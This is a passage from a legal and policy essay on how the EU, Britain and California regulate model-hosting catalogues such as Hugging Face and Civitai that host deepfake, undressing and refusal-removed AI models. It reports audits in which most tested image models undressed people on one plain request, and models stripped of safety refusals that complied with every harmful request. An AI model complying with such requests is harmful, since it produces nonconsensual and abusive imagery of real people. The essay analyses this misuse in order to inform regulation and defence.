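The ban has gaps. Under the Act, placing something on the market means supplying it for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A hobbyist who shares the adapter of Mira for fun can argue that this is not commercial, unless they sell early access to it. The Act calls a user with duties a "deployer", and its definition excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. A man who makes fake nudes of Mira at home therefore does not breach Article 5, though he may be committing a crime under national law.

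A larger gap may be that Article 5 covers AI systems but does not mention models. A recital to the AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, describes models as components that need something more, such as a user interface, to become systems. On this reading, the adapter alone is not a system, and whoever builds an app around it breaks the law. A regulator would be stretching the text to impose a fine on the basis that an adapter with only one use is effectively a system, though that is a fair description of how people use it.

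The ban affects hosts mainly through the Digital Services Act (DSA). A complete undressing app is now illegal in itself, and anybody can see that from its listing, so a proper notice about it should give the host actual knowledge. A notice claiming that a general image model lacks adequate safeguards is much less likely to do so, because the host would have to judge what was foreseeable, how much modification the misuse took and whether the safeguards were reasonable. That is close to the detailed legal examination that the DSA does not require.

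### The British offence

Section 72 of Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. A thing includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, so the offence does not depend on whether something counts as a model or a system. Model weights are information in electronic form, so an adapter made for this purpose is covered even without its base model. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. If a company commits the offence with the consent or connivance of a director or manager, that person is also guilty.

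Parliament passed the Act in April 2026, but the offence does not apply until ministers set a start date. Only certain provisions took effect on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police forces. In late August, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked the offence and its counterparts for Scotland and Northern Ireland as prospective.

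A model counts as a generator only if it was "made or adapted" to produce abuse images. An adapter trained on such images qualifies, but an image model that merely could produce them does not. A model with its refusals removed is a less clear case. Its modifier adapted it to produce anything at all, and prosecutors would have to persuade a jury that this included adapting it to produce abuse images. Comments under the listing might settle the point.

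A host, meaning an internet service that stores a user's file, commits no offence if it did not know when it received the file that the file was or contained a generator, and if it promptly removes the file or blocks access once it does know. As under the DSA, the user must not be acting under the host's authority or control. This rule is more generous than the one for everyone else, because it can protect a host that had cause to suspect what the file was. An archivist who copies the file to a second catalogue has to prove that they neither knew what it was nor had cause to suspect it.

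The rule gives a host little reason to investigate whether a model produces abuse images, and the obvious test, prompting it for some, would create illegal material. The Act lets ministers authorise organisations to hold abuse-image generators for testing. A host without that permission would have to judge a model from its model card, its training data if the uploader names it, and users' comments on the page.

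Britain has also created separate offences for nudification tools, which make fake intimate images of real people. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published on 15 October, is guidance for police on those offences.

### Whether a catalogue is a distributor

The AI Act puts duties on distributors as well as providers. A site that offers files to millions of people is usually not a distributor under the Act, though it looks like one in the everyday sense. Determining whether a site is legally a distributor takes several steps.

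The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines cover general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. A developer who uploads such a model to someone else's online repository is its provider, so the host normally is not. The host may instead be a distributor, defined in the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces as anyone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who makes an AI system available on the EU market.

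The Act's definition of "distributor" covers only AI systems. The definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market" in the same article also cover general-purpose models, so the omission of models looks deliberate. A host that lists only weights is therefore not a distributor under the Act. A host whose listing bundles weights with a program and an interface is more likely to be one.

Making a system available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and free supply can qualify. Hugging Face does not charge for ordinary downloads, but it sells subscriptions and computing power to the people its free files attract, so it would struggle to argue that its catalogue is non-commercial. Nvidia would struggle more, while a university or government would have a better argument.

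Whether hosting a model counts as "supply" remains open. A host can argue that the uploader supplies the model and the site only stores the file. EU product safety law gives this some support, because the general regulation of 2023 puts online marketplaces in a separate category from distributors. But a marketplace usually introduces a buyer to a seller who ships the goods, while a catalogue delivers the file from its own servers.

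Even if a host lost on every step, the consequences would be modest. The Act's specific duties for distributors, such as checking for the CE conformity mark and the accompanying documents, apply only to high-risk systems, for example software that ranks job applicants. The Article 5 bans concern placing a system on the market, which means supplying it for the first time, and a distributor by definition supplies the system only after that.

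An exception may arise when a hobbyist uploads an undressing app non-commercially. The hobbyist has then not placed it on the market, so the catalogue may have been the first to supply it commercially, and a regulator could argue that the host itself broke the ban. Hosts would be more exposed for amateurs' uploads than for companies', which lawmakers can hardly have intended. But Article 2(5) leaves the DSA's rules on intermediary liability untouched, so the host would be exempt until it knew about the app. That provision also removes much of the conflict that Gorwa and Veale feared between distributor duties and the hosting exemption.

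### California's rule for hosting platforms

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), usually called AB 853, creates a duty specifically for catalogues. From 1 January 2027, hosting platforms may not "knowingly make available" any generative system that fails to place the disclosures state law requires. These are hidden, machine-readable markings in generated pictures, video and sound that record where the material came from. Text needs no marking, so the rule does not apply to a language model such as Alder-8B.

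A hosting platform is any website or application that offers the source code or weights of a generative system for download by a resident of the state, whether or not it charges. (The definition is missing a word, but this is the natural reading.) There is no minimum size, so the rule covers a research group's project page as well as Hugging Face. The state's Attorney General, a city attorney or a county's lawyers can sue for a penalty of $5,000 per violation. Each day counts as a new violation for model developers and large social media sites, but that provision does not mention hosting platforms. The law also does not define a single violation for a catalogue. If each listing is one violation, the penalty for ten thousand unmarked image models would be $50 million.

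When the legislature passed AB 853, the marking requirement applied only to developers whose systems had more than a million monthly users. A second bill, SB 1000, removed that threshold. It became law on 30 September 2026 and took effect at once (CalMatters, 2026). This is a significant change for catalogues, because a requirement that had covered the models of perhaps a dozen large companies now covers any image, video or audio generator that Californians can download, including a hobbyist's. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its June analysis *SB 1000* (2026), had listed the removal among "various minor adjustments".

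As amended, the law requires the marking to record the developer's name, the system's name and version, the time, a unique identifier and whether the system created or altered the content. The marking must be permanent or extremely hard to remove. These requirements apply only "to the extent it is technically feasible". Developers no longer have to offer users a visible label. They must still provide a free tool that detects the marking, but may now point to someone else's tool.

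A draft of the bill would have required developers to withdraw the licence of anyone who removed the marking. In June GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model company Black Forest Labs objected that open-source licences are irrevocable by design. They wanted the bill to require only that developers inform downstream users. Kühn (2026), of the Software Freedom Conservancy, replied that GitHub had misdescribed how such licences work, and that the AI systems at issue are not free software anyway.

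The final text gives the companies much of what they wanted. In the version that CalMatters reproduces, a developer who learns that an identifiable licensee has made a system non-compliant has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice. A licensee who gets a notice must fix the system or stop using and offering it, and report back within 96 hours. If the licensee does neither, the developer reports them to the Attorney General. Developers do not have to look for offenders, but SB 1000 gives hosting platforms no such assurance.

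### A marking that the user can switch off

Suppose Alder's image model comes with a small program that writes the hidden marking into each finished picture, and a user can switch it off in the settings. Is this a system that places disclosures?

On a stricter reading, the model does not comply, because the law requires a marking in any picture the system creates and this one can create pictures without it. That reading would rule out nearly every open image model, since anyone with the weights can always run them with different software that leaves out the marking. Some developers train the marking into the weights instead, but further training can weaken or remove it.

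The more sensible reading is that marking by default is enough. The law requires that the marking in a finished picture be hard to remove, not that the system be impossible to run without it. The feasibility clause supports this reading, because Alder can turn the marking on but can't stop a stranger from turning it off. Default marking won't stop determined forgers, but neither would the strict reading, because they already have older models. Default marking would still label pictures made by the many people who never open the settings.

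It is also unclear what the host has to know. If courts follow the definition of "knowingly" in California's Penal Code, which requires knowledge of the facts but not of the law, the host need not know that the listing is unlawful. The host knows that it lists the file, so the question would be whether it also knows that the particular system places no marking.

| Listing | Does it place the marking? | What the host knows |
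|---|---|---|
| Alder's image model, marking on by default | Probably | Nothing amiss |
| A copy without the marking program, titled "no watermark" | No | Enough, once an employee reads the title or a complaint |
| The same copy under a neutral title | No | Nothing, until somebody tests or reports it |
| Alder's weights alone | Only if Alder trained the marking into them | That the program is missing, if anyone checks the file list |
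| The adapter of Mira | Depends on the software that loads it | Little, and an adapter may not be a "system" at all |

A host's staff may also know generally that many of the image models on the site don't mark their output. AB 853 refers to "a GenAI system", which suggests that general awareness is not enough, but the law has no notice procedure like the DSA's to settle the point. Deliberate ignorance is also risky, because in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court treated people as knowing a fact if they believed it highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

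The easiest way for a host to comply is to require every uploader to declare whether their system adds the marking. The host would then have to remove the models of everyone who honestly answered no, but would not know who had lied. It could also block Californian visitors from all undeclared image models, which would be simple but would cut off a lot of harmless work.

Catalogue operators may prefer to challenge AB 853 in court. Section 230 bars treating a host as the publisher of other people's content and overrides state laws that conflict with it, and a penalty for listing someone else's file looks like such treatment. In August 2025 a federal judge relied on Section 230 to strike down another California law, which required large platforms to remove deceptive election deepfakes. California could reply that AB 853 regulates how a tool works, not what people say with it. That reply again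 raises the unsettled question of whether model weights are speech or a product.

### Firms that keep a deepfake site running

Nudification sites drew more than 200 million visits in the first half of 2024, according to a lawsuit against their operators cited by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The operators are often anonymous or abroad, so California has also targeted the firms they depend on. AB 621, signed on the same day as AB 853, lets victims sue people who knowingly help to create or spread sexual deepfakes, and lets public prosecutors seek penalties. A firm whose service enables a deepfake pornography site to keep operating is presumed to be helping knowingly if it receives evidence of what the site does and has not stopped serving it within 30 days. The law firm Pillsbury advises companies to avoid hosting deepfake pornography without consent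 and to remove it once they receive notice.

Payment processors and web hosts are the obvious targets. Whether a model catalogue is also a target depends on how the site gets its model. A site that has already downloaded the weights would keep running if the catalogue removed the listing, so the catalogue is hardly enabling its continued operation. A site that downloads the files again whenever it rents a new server is more dependent on the catalogue. If a site sends its customers' photographs to a model running on the catalogue's own machines, the catalogue could shut the site down the same day, and would have little excuse for failing to do so after 30 days' warning.

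## When the catalogue also runs the model

A man who wants a fake nude of Mira can get one from a catalogue in two ways. He can download an image model and the adapter trained on her photographs, install both on a computer with a good graphics card, and learn to prompt them. Or he can open a hosted app in his browser, upload one ordinary photograph of her and type a sentence. The app requires no adapter or skill, and the catalogue's own machines may generate the picture.

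### Storing, ranking and running

A host that only stores a model has no further part once a user downloads a copy. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found a huge rise in downloadable deepfake models on Hugging Face and Civitai in *Deepfakes on Demand*, but the host of such a model does the same work however many pictures a user makes with it. A host that runs the model uses processor time to generate every picture.

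Ranking falls between the two. The host's software decides which apps a visitor sees first, but plays no part in how the visitor then uses them. The EU's highest court held in *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011) that a marketplace can lose the hosting exemption by promoting particular offers or improving their presentation. It held in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021) that automatic recommendations alone don't have that effect. A "trending" list computed from users' likes is therefore probably safe in the EU, while an employee who chose to feature an undressing app on the front page would put the exemption at risk. American courts disagree about recommendations, as the TikTok case showed.

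### The audit of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 the European nonprofit AI Forensics published *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an audit of Hugging Face's hosted apps that began with their code. On 25 June, Bouchaud and Semenzin collected the most-liked apps for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each, and used a language model, GLM-5.2, to review the code of those that output images or video. There were nearly 500 of these, according to a letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). About 3% of them checked their output for unwanted material, typically with Stable Diffusion's own nudity detector, and none checked the user's prompt or photograph.

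The language model may have misread some of the code. A larger limitation is that an app's code doesn't show safeguards outside it. The model itself may refuse harmful requests, or the app may send requests to another company's server that screens them.

The second test partly filled that gap. The researchers took the models behind the image-editing apps that Hugging Face ranked highest by default, and asked each one, in a single plain request, to undress a person in a computer-generated photograph. Seven of the nine models complied. Nine is a small sample, but these models were behind the apps that the site showed visitors first.

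The third test measured demand. Bouchaud and Semenzin put up image-editing apps that logged each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. They didn't advertise the apps as sexual. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. Google's Gemma 4, an AI model, classed 73% of them as sexual, and the researchers checked a subset by hand. Most of the rest were routine edits such as removing a background.

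Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. Recognisable public figures appeared in only 3.6% of requests. Minors were the target of 6.7% of the sexual requests, or about 53. Even if the classifier was wrong about half of these, unadvertised apps received about 25 such requests in a week.

It is doubtful that the 73% is a lower bound, because people who get an error message often reword the request and try again, and removing duplicates doesn't catch rewording. The researchers call it a lower bound because they expect an app marketed for nudes to attract more sexual requests. To protect users, they logged no accounts or internet addresses, so nobody can tell whether the roughly 790 sexual requests came from 700 people or 70. They also couldn't tell how many of the people pictured were real, or whether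 any had consented.

Still, a high share is plausible. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, points out that mainstream services such as Gemini and ChatGPT will remove a background but refuse to make fake nudes, so people who want fake nudes have to go elsewhere.

The audit covered only public apps, not private or gated ones, and drew no legal conclusions. It explicitly did not accuse Hugging Face of being the source of the tools or the pictures. The project's web page, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), is less careful and accuses Hugging Face of "helping users compare, benchmark and optimize" undressing tools. Users wrote those comparisons, which score rival services on price and how well they preserve a face, and Hugging Face stored them. That is ordinary hosting, however unpleasant the text. The case against the company is much stronger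 for the apps it runs.

### What a host could check

Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content that involves minors or is made without explicit consent. According to the Joint Economic Committee letter, which relies on reporting by WIRED, the company acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards of some image-editing developers and said it was working on it. The company also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible.

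This argument has some merit, because a hosted app can be almost any program, and its builder decides how it handles a photograph and a prompt. The host sees the traffic but may not know which part of it is the request.

AI Forensics answered on 5 August with a prototype that tests apps automatically. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026) explain the method in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (NCII stands for non-consensual intimate imagery). One program checks whether the output is sexual, and another checks whether the face in it matches the face in the original photograph. If both are true, the app can undress whoever is in the photograph. The face check is needed because people also make sexual pictures of invented or consenting adults, so nudity alone isn't enough to identify an undressing app.

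The test works only if a program can operate the apps. Bouchaud and Faddoul found that 83% of the 55 top trending image-editing apps used Gradio, a standard toolkit for building such apps, which usually allows this. They say the prototype found "multiple" apps that could undress people, but give no count or error rate. They concede that the threshold for a matching face is arbitrary, that some degrading pictures involve no nudity, and that the method misses fakes of celebrities made without an uploaded photograph.

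The prototype sends an app a request and checks what comes back. It filters nothing, so it does not refute what Hugging Face said, but it does undermine the idea that a host can do nothing unless it can read all the traffic. A host could test the few hundred image-editing apps that visitors see first, using a computer-generated adult face, and test them again whenever the code changed. The host would have to vary the test photograph, because a builder could try to recognise it and refuse only that one.

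Unlike an ordinary web host, Hugging Face could also build a filter into Gradio, the toolkit it bought in 2021, and leave it on by default. Determined builders would remove the filter, since Gradio is open source, but many of the apps in the audit probably lacked one because nobody had bothered to add it. Builders can control which requests their apps fulfill, as Bouchaud and Semenzin did when they logged every request to their own apps and fulfilled none.

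### Questions from Washington and Paris

Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, on 30 July. She asked what review an image-editing app went through before it became public, how many apps the company had found that could make such pictures, and how many it had removed. She also asked which technical limits had prevented filtering, if the company had tried it, and how a person who appears in a fake can report the app that made it.

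She asked Hugging Face to distinguish its own role in preventing misuse from those of a hosted app's operator, the underlying model's developer and any outside service provider. Her letter cites an article by Bao Kham Chau and George He, who describe the companies that control AI infrastructure as landlords and argue that these companies should take reasonable steps once they learn of harmful activity.

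Hassan set a deadline of 20 August, but Hugging Face does not appear to have published an answer. The letter was a request for information, so the company was not legally required to reply.

Loupia (2026) reported on 30 July, in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, that France's High Commissioner for Childhood, Sarah El Haïry, had referred the findings to the European Commission, Pharos (the French police service for reports of illegal online content) and Arcom (the French media regulator). None of them seems to have announced an outcome.

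Arcom may be best placed to act. It enforces the DSA against hosts whose main European base is in France, and Hugging Face has an office in Paris. The Commission's strongest powers under the DSA cover only the largest platforms, and catalogues tend to be smaller. Pharos deals with specific illegal items, so it would need the web addresses of apps or pictures.

The EU's ban on undressing systems was not yet in force when El Haïry acted. Since 2 December it has covered hosted apps built for undressing people, because a hosted app is plainly a system. Stan's article, published the day before El Haïry acted, presents the ban as failing to address the problem because the tools are available upstream on Hugging Face and need not be apps. That is a fair concern about model weights published without an app.

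### The argument that running a model forfeits immunity

Suppose the man uploads Mira's photograph to a hosted app and gets the picture he wanted. Her lawyer could argue that the host's legal protection covers only other people's material, and that the host partly created this picture. The argument has four premises.

The first is that the picture is new. Nobody uploaded a nude of Mira, so the host cannot say it merely stored one. But this doesn't prove much, because other people supplied everything that went into the picture. The man supplied the photograph and the request, the app builder wrote the code, and some developer trained the model. In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), an American appeals court held that a star rating that Yelp's software computed from users' reviews was still the users' information. Mira's lawyer could reply that the model added a naked body, whereas averaging reviews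 adds nothing to them.

Next, the lawyer must show that the host made the picture, at least in part. American judges have disagreed about a similar question in copyright law. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), an appeals court held that customers who recorded programmes on a cable company's servers made the copies themselves, like customers using a shop's photocopier. In *American Broadcasting v. Aereo* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a company streaming television from thousands of tiny antennas itself performed the programmes, although each customer chose what to watch. A catalogue that runs strangers' apps looks more like the photocopier shop than like Aereo.

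The third premise is the weakest. Under Section 230, the host can be liable only if it contributed to what makes the picture unlawful, and a processor does the same kind of arithmetic whether the app is undressing Mira or removing a lamp post. To show that the host contributed, her lawyer would need evidence that it knew what the app was for or had chosen to support it. The position would be different if Nvidia bought Hugging Face and the picture came from Nvidia's own image model, running on the catalogue's machines in an app Nvidia had built, because only the photograph and the request would then have come from somebody else.

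Finally, her claim must be about running the app, not listing it, because American law treats decisions about what to list as publishing. A host can list a model without running it, as Delangue's offer to keep GPT-4chan on the site with its playground switched off shows. The offer also answers a host who might object that the only way to stop an app is to take it down.

A similar question arises in European law. The DSA's exemption covers storing what users provide, but under its recitals a host loses the exemption if it takes an active role that gives it knowledge of the material or control over it. The recitals also list cloud computing as a kind of hosting, so a host can't lose the exemption just by running a customer's program. Whether the host has had a proper notice about the app matters more, as it does with a stored file.

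Even if all four premises hold, Mira, like Dana, still needs a law that makes the host liable. But causation would be easier for her to prove than for Dana, because a server log might link one picture to one machine at a particular minute.

### Free, paid and third-party computing

The strength of the argument depends on who owns the processor and who pays for it. A hosted app may run on the host's own machines at the host's expense, on a machine that the app's builder rents from the host, or on another company's servers.

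| | Free, at the host's expense | Rented from the host | A third party's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the host help to make the picture? | Arguably | Less clearly, since the builder chose and paid for the machine | Hardly, unless it forwards the requests |
| Did it contribute to the illegality? | If it knew of the misuse or favoured the app | If it knew of the misuse | At most by promoting the app |
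| Can it stop the app but leave the page up? | Yes | Yes, by ending the rental | Only if requests pass through its systems |
| Who else could Mira sue? | The builder, perhaps only a pseudonym | The builder, who has left payment details | The builder and the company running the model |

Mira's case is strongest when the host provides free computing, because the host then pays for each picture and sets the limits on use. If employees decide which apps deserve free processors, the host has also chosen to support this one. That choice would be weak evidence if it was based on the app's popularity, but much stronger if somebody had reviewed and tried the app first.

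Charging for the machine could help the host, because a company that rents out processors by the hour looks like any other cloud provider. Few people would blame the firm that rented Quill the servers it used to write threats to Dana. In *Google France* (2010), the EU's highest court held that taking payment does not by itself disqualify a service from the hosting exemption. Payment counts against the host once it knows what the app does, because it is then earning money from every hour of abuse. A share of the builder's takings would be worse for the host than a flat hourly rent, since its income would rise with the number of pictures.

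If another company's servers run the model, the catalogue may supply only the web page and a small program that passes the photograph along. In that case the catalogue didn't make the picture, and Mira should pursue the company that did. A catalogue that forwards requests through its own account and adds a fee is an exception, because it can refuse to forward them. Mira may also have trouble finding out which company runs the model. An app's public code often shows which service it calls, but a builder can keep the address in a private setting that only the builder and the catalogue can look up.

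## How catalogues decide what to remove, and whether removal works

Few laws make a model itself illegal, so most takedowns are based on the catalogue's own rules. A host can write nearly any rules it likes, but it has to apply them to files that nobody can read, and other people may have copies by the time it acts.

### Hugging Face's rules and complaints

Hugging Face's first terms, from May 2021, let it remove anything it had "a concern" about. Gorwa and Veale trace how the rules changed after that. In August 2022, two months after GPT-4chan was released, the company introduced a content policy that set standards only for comments and discussions. It left standards for models and datasets to a public consultation. In June 2023, the company replaced the policy with a single list of rules covering everything on the site.

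Hugging Face's current content policy dates from April 2025, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, which tracks websites' terms. The policy bans anything unlawful, all sexual content involving minors, and sexual content used for harassment or made without explicit consent. For computer crime, ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes a ban on content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and on content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". Uploaders must also take steps beforehand to reduce the risk that a model could produce child abuse or pro-terror material, which ConductAtlas labels as a duty for Australian users. Hugging Face reserves the right to act against new kinds of content as AI develops.

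The rule on real people is less clear. In August 2023, the list restricted anything published without the explicit consent of the people it represented. In July 2025, 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbade a model of a real person if it wasn't used for sexual or unlawful purposes. On that reading, an adapter of Mira with no sexual description or sample pictures would be allowed.

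Any user can report a listing by choosing a reason (ethical, legal, not working or other) and describing the problem. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, this opens a public discussion, so Mira would have to draw public attention to the fake pictures to report them this way. She could email the company's safety team instead. Copyright owners can send takedown notices to a separate address. If the uploader responds with a counter-notice, the owner has 14 US business days to take legal action.

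The company can disable or remove a listing and suspend or close an account, but it also uses milder measures. In *Illegal or restricted content*, the employee no-mad told the owner of a flagged hosted app that they could still edit it, and that its page would return once they had reviewed the gallery and either added safeguards or removed the offending material.

People who disagree with a decision can write to Hugging Face's legal department and then go to an independent dispute body certified under the DSA. Hugging Face promises to take part in good faith. ConductAtlas points out that the company's policy sets no notice period before a suspension and no deadline for resolving a complaint. Hugging Face could therefore leave a report like the one about the hobbyist's model unanswered for two months without breaking its own rules, although doing so would breach the DSA.

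### GPT-4chan and the singing Xi Jinping

After Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan in 2022, an employee wrote that the staff "couldn't identify a licensing / gating mechanism" that would restrict the model to research. Nearly every downloadable model lacks such a mechanism, so this can't be the whole reason for the block. GPT-4chan differed from other models because its maker had already deployed it on a real forum, and the block is best explained as a response to that known misuse.

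In 2022 and 2023 Hugging Face also removed models connected with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, including at least one that let users make him sing. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, a co-founder said one model was removed because it broke the licence of the voice software it was built with, which forbade "political purposes", and Hugging Face's terms, which forbade impersonation without consent. 404 Media found that models that made Joe Biden sing were still on the site.

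The licence might explain the difference if the Biden models used other software, but the ban on impersonation can't, because it applied equally to both men. China had blocked Hugging Face shortly before, so people suspected the company of trying to please Beijing, but there is no proof. Gorwa and Veale found that the company had partly blacked out the one request it published and had removed another Xi model without publishing any request. They couldn't tell whether the complaint came from a government, the software's developers or someone else.

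GitHub had handled a similar case differently. In 2021 an industry association in Beijing asked it to take down several Xi voice generators for breaking Chinese law, and many were still accessible from Europe two years later.

Hugging Face's reliance on licences lets every upstream developer write rules for its catalogue. Its policy covers breaches of any "applicable License", and uploaders may choose or write any licence they like. The licence of Baichuan 2, a Chinese language model, requires users to obey Chinese law, and that of Falcon 180B, from Abu Dhabi, forbids harming "living beings". The DSA now requires hosts to apply their terms objectively and proportionately, with regard to users' freedom of expression, so a European who today uploaded a model of Xi singing could challenge its removal by pointing to how Hugging Face treated Biden models.

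### Civitai and the payment firms

Civitai had almost no rules when it opened in late 2022. Its staff said on Reddit that they had copied their terms from a standard hosting contract and that "none of us are lawyers". In 2023 the site began requiring pictures for models of real people to meet a "conservative high school dress code". Moderators checked a model's new pictures only if the uploader had marked the model as showing a real person, and anyone planning to make fake nudes had good reason not to mark it.

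Card payment processors then forced Civitai to adopt much stricter rules. In April 2025 the site banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes, and stopped people from earning money with real people's likenesses, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Its payment processor was still not satisfied, and 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that the site had to stop taking cards on 23 May.

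The day before, Civitai had announced that it would remove every model and picture of a real person. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) calls this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". The ban covers innocent pictures too, including fan art of Indiana Jones, because Harrison Ford played him. Civitai also cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed that week, and the EU's AI Act, though neither law banned such models outright at the time.

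A ban this broad is at least easy to apply, because a moderator has to decide only whether a model shows a real person, not whether that person consented or what users intend. But it also removes models that could be used for satire, such as two that depicted Vladimir Putin. Uploaders have nobody to appeal to, because the payment firms that demanded the rule have no dealings with them. Civitai says it is working on ways to verify consent that might let some of these models return.

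Few hosts could ignore pressure from payment processors. Civitai says 29,500 people bought its on-site currency in April 2025, compared with 13,800 in a later month that year. Its competitor Tensor.Art announced similar restrictions in July, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. In October Civitai got card payments back through Stripe, but only for a separate, cleaner site. In April 2026 it made its main address safe for work and moved mature material to another one, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*.

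Civitai's *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025) explains how the company enforces its rules. Software scans prompts, descriptions and usernames, classifies pictures, and looks for celebrities' faces. Thorn, a child protection group, helps detect abuse images. Users submit millions of picture ratings a month through a moderation game.

All of these checks examine the words and pictures around a model. An adapter of Mira with a nondescript name and no samples would give them almost nothing to examine, and a celebrity detector is unlikely to recognize her face. Civitai's account doesn't mention appeals. The company reportedly had fewer than ten employees in 2023, and if it is still small enough, the DSA does not require it to run an internal complaints system.

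### Refusal-removed models

Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. That is about 0.2% of the catalogue. Uploaders choose their own tags, so the count misses some of these models. But compressed copies are often listed separately, so the number of distinct models may be much smaller.

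In early October Hugging Face took down a model that its uploader had marketed for offensive hacking. The same uploader had another version of the same base model, also altered to remove refusals but with no mention of hacking in its title, which stayed up behind a page of conditions. Models from other people that were openly marketed for attacks also stayed up, including one whose makers said they had tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the rest.

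The policy bans content "designed" for attacks, and defenders of models with their refusals removed rely on that word. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, calls the safeguards censorship and says that the process only "turns a model into an answering machine". Such models do have legitimate uses. A security tester may need working attack code to check a client's network, and a crime novelist may want a convincing blackmail letter that other models won't write. Defenders argue that if the same file can be used legitimately or harmfully, blame should fall on whoever uses it for harm.

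Alan Woodward, a computer security expert at the University of Surrey, objects to the scale of distribution. He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but sees offering the result to everyone as different. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, warns that near-frontier capability is now available "to anyone, regardless of intent". Both Weidmann and Kurtz have something to sell or promote. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research the technique builds on, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn".

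Both sides agree about determined criminals, but they disagree about people who would do harm with a ready-made file and wouldn't bother to make one. Nobody has counted these people. There are probably many who would make fake nudes, since the bait apps in the AI Forensics audit drew hundreds of sexual requests in a week from people who only had to upload a photograph. There may be fewer who would attempt serious hacking, because running a strong open model requires expensive machines, and anyone able to run one could probably strip its safeguards too.

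The danger also depends heavily on the base model. In September Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. With its safety restrictions removed, it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. A weak model from 2023 with its refusals removed carries the same tag but can do far less damage.

A host could therefore set its rule by capability, which it could often judge from published tests of the base model. It could leave weak models alone and either reject or gate versions of the strongest models that have been altered to stop refusing requests. Rejecting these versions would do more than gating them. Gorwa and Veale suggest that a gate may be little more than "friction theatre" when nobody verifies the contact details that downloaders give.

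GitHub judges an AI tool by its context, including how its makers configured and marketed it, according to GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*. Hugging Face seems to have done something similar in October. This approach catches uploaders who advertise a harmful use, but they can avoid it by choosing a blander title. It also wouldn't catch the hobbyist's version of Alder-8B, whose tag says it refuses nothing but doesn't suggest using it to threaten anybody.

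GitHub has a separate rule for code that exploits security flaws. In 2021 it removed an example of such code that attacked Microsoft's email software, and researchers protested, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. GitHub then adopted the rule, which targets code that uses GitHub itself to deliver an attack in progress. In *Active Malware or Exploits*, GitHub promises to make restrictions temporary where feasible and not to purge dual-use material permanently. Temporary restrictions suit exploit code, which loses much of its value once people have installed the fix, but they suit a model stripped of its refusals less well, because no fix will make the model harmless.

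Alder may have a simpler option. If its licence requires derivatives to carry the same ban on harassment, and the hobbyist left the ban out, Alder can report a licence breach. The host could then remove the listing without deciding whether models with their refusals removed are acceptable.

### What happened to the models that Civitai banned

404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted in May 2025 that Civitai's ban would hamper makers of fake pornography "at least temporarily". Users had already begun saving the banned models. They organised in a channel on the chat service Discord, which grew to hundreds of members, and shared a program that copied models in batches from Civitai to Hugging Face. By July, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face.

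Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to the researchers whose list 404 Media used. The copies 404 Media found amount to about one in ten of the deleted models. The true share could be higher, because this counts only the copies a reporter had traced by then, and the volunteers were still uploading. Even so, the ban probably made many models harder to get.

Because the copies had uninformative names, the volunteers ran a separate website for finding them. Visitors could look up a model by its old name, address or hash and get sample pictures and links to the copies. The arrangement depended on both sites, since Hugging Face held the files and people needed the volunteers' website to identify them.

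In July 2025 a reporter sent Hugging Face a list of links, including some to models made for generating pornographic pictures of celebrities. The company removed some of them but left others up, and did not ban the accounts that had uploaded them in bulk, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. A spokeswoman invited people to report anything else they found. This approach leaves outsiders to identify disguised files and report them.

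### The Monet study

In September 2026, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) reported a much larger measurement in *Monet*. They searched eight sites and found 23,947 image models built for harmful uses, which they defined as uses prohibited or restricted by the published rules of at least one of seven of the sites. The eighth, CivArchive, publishes no content rules. It collects models from other sites and links to copies of their files.

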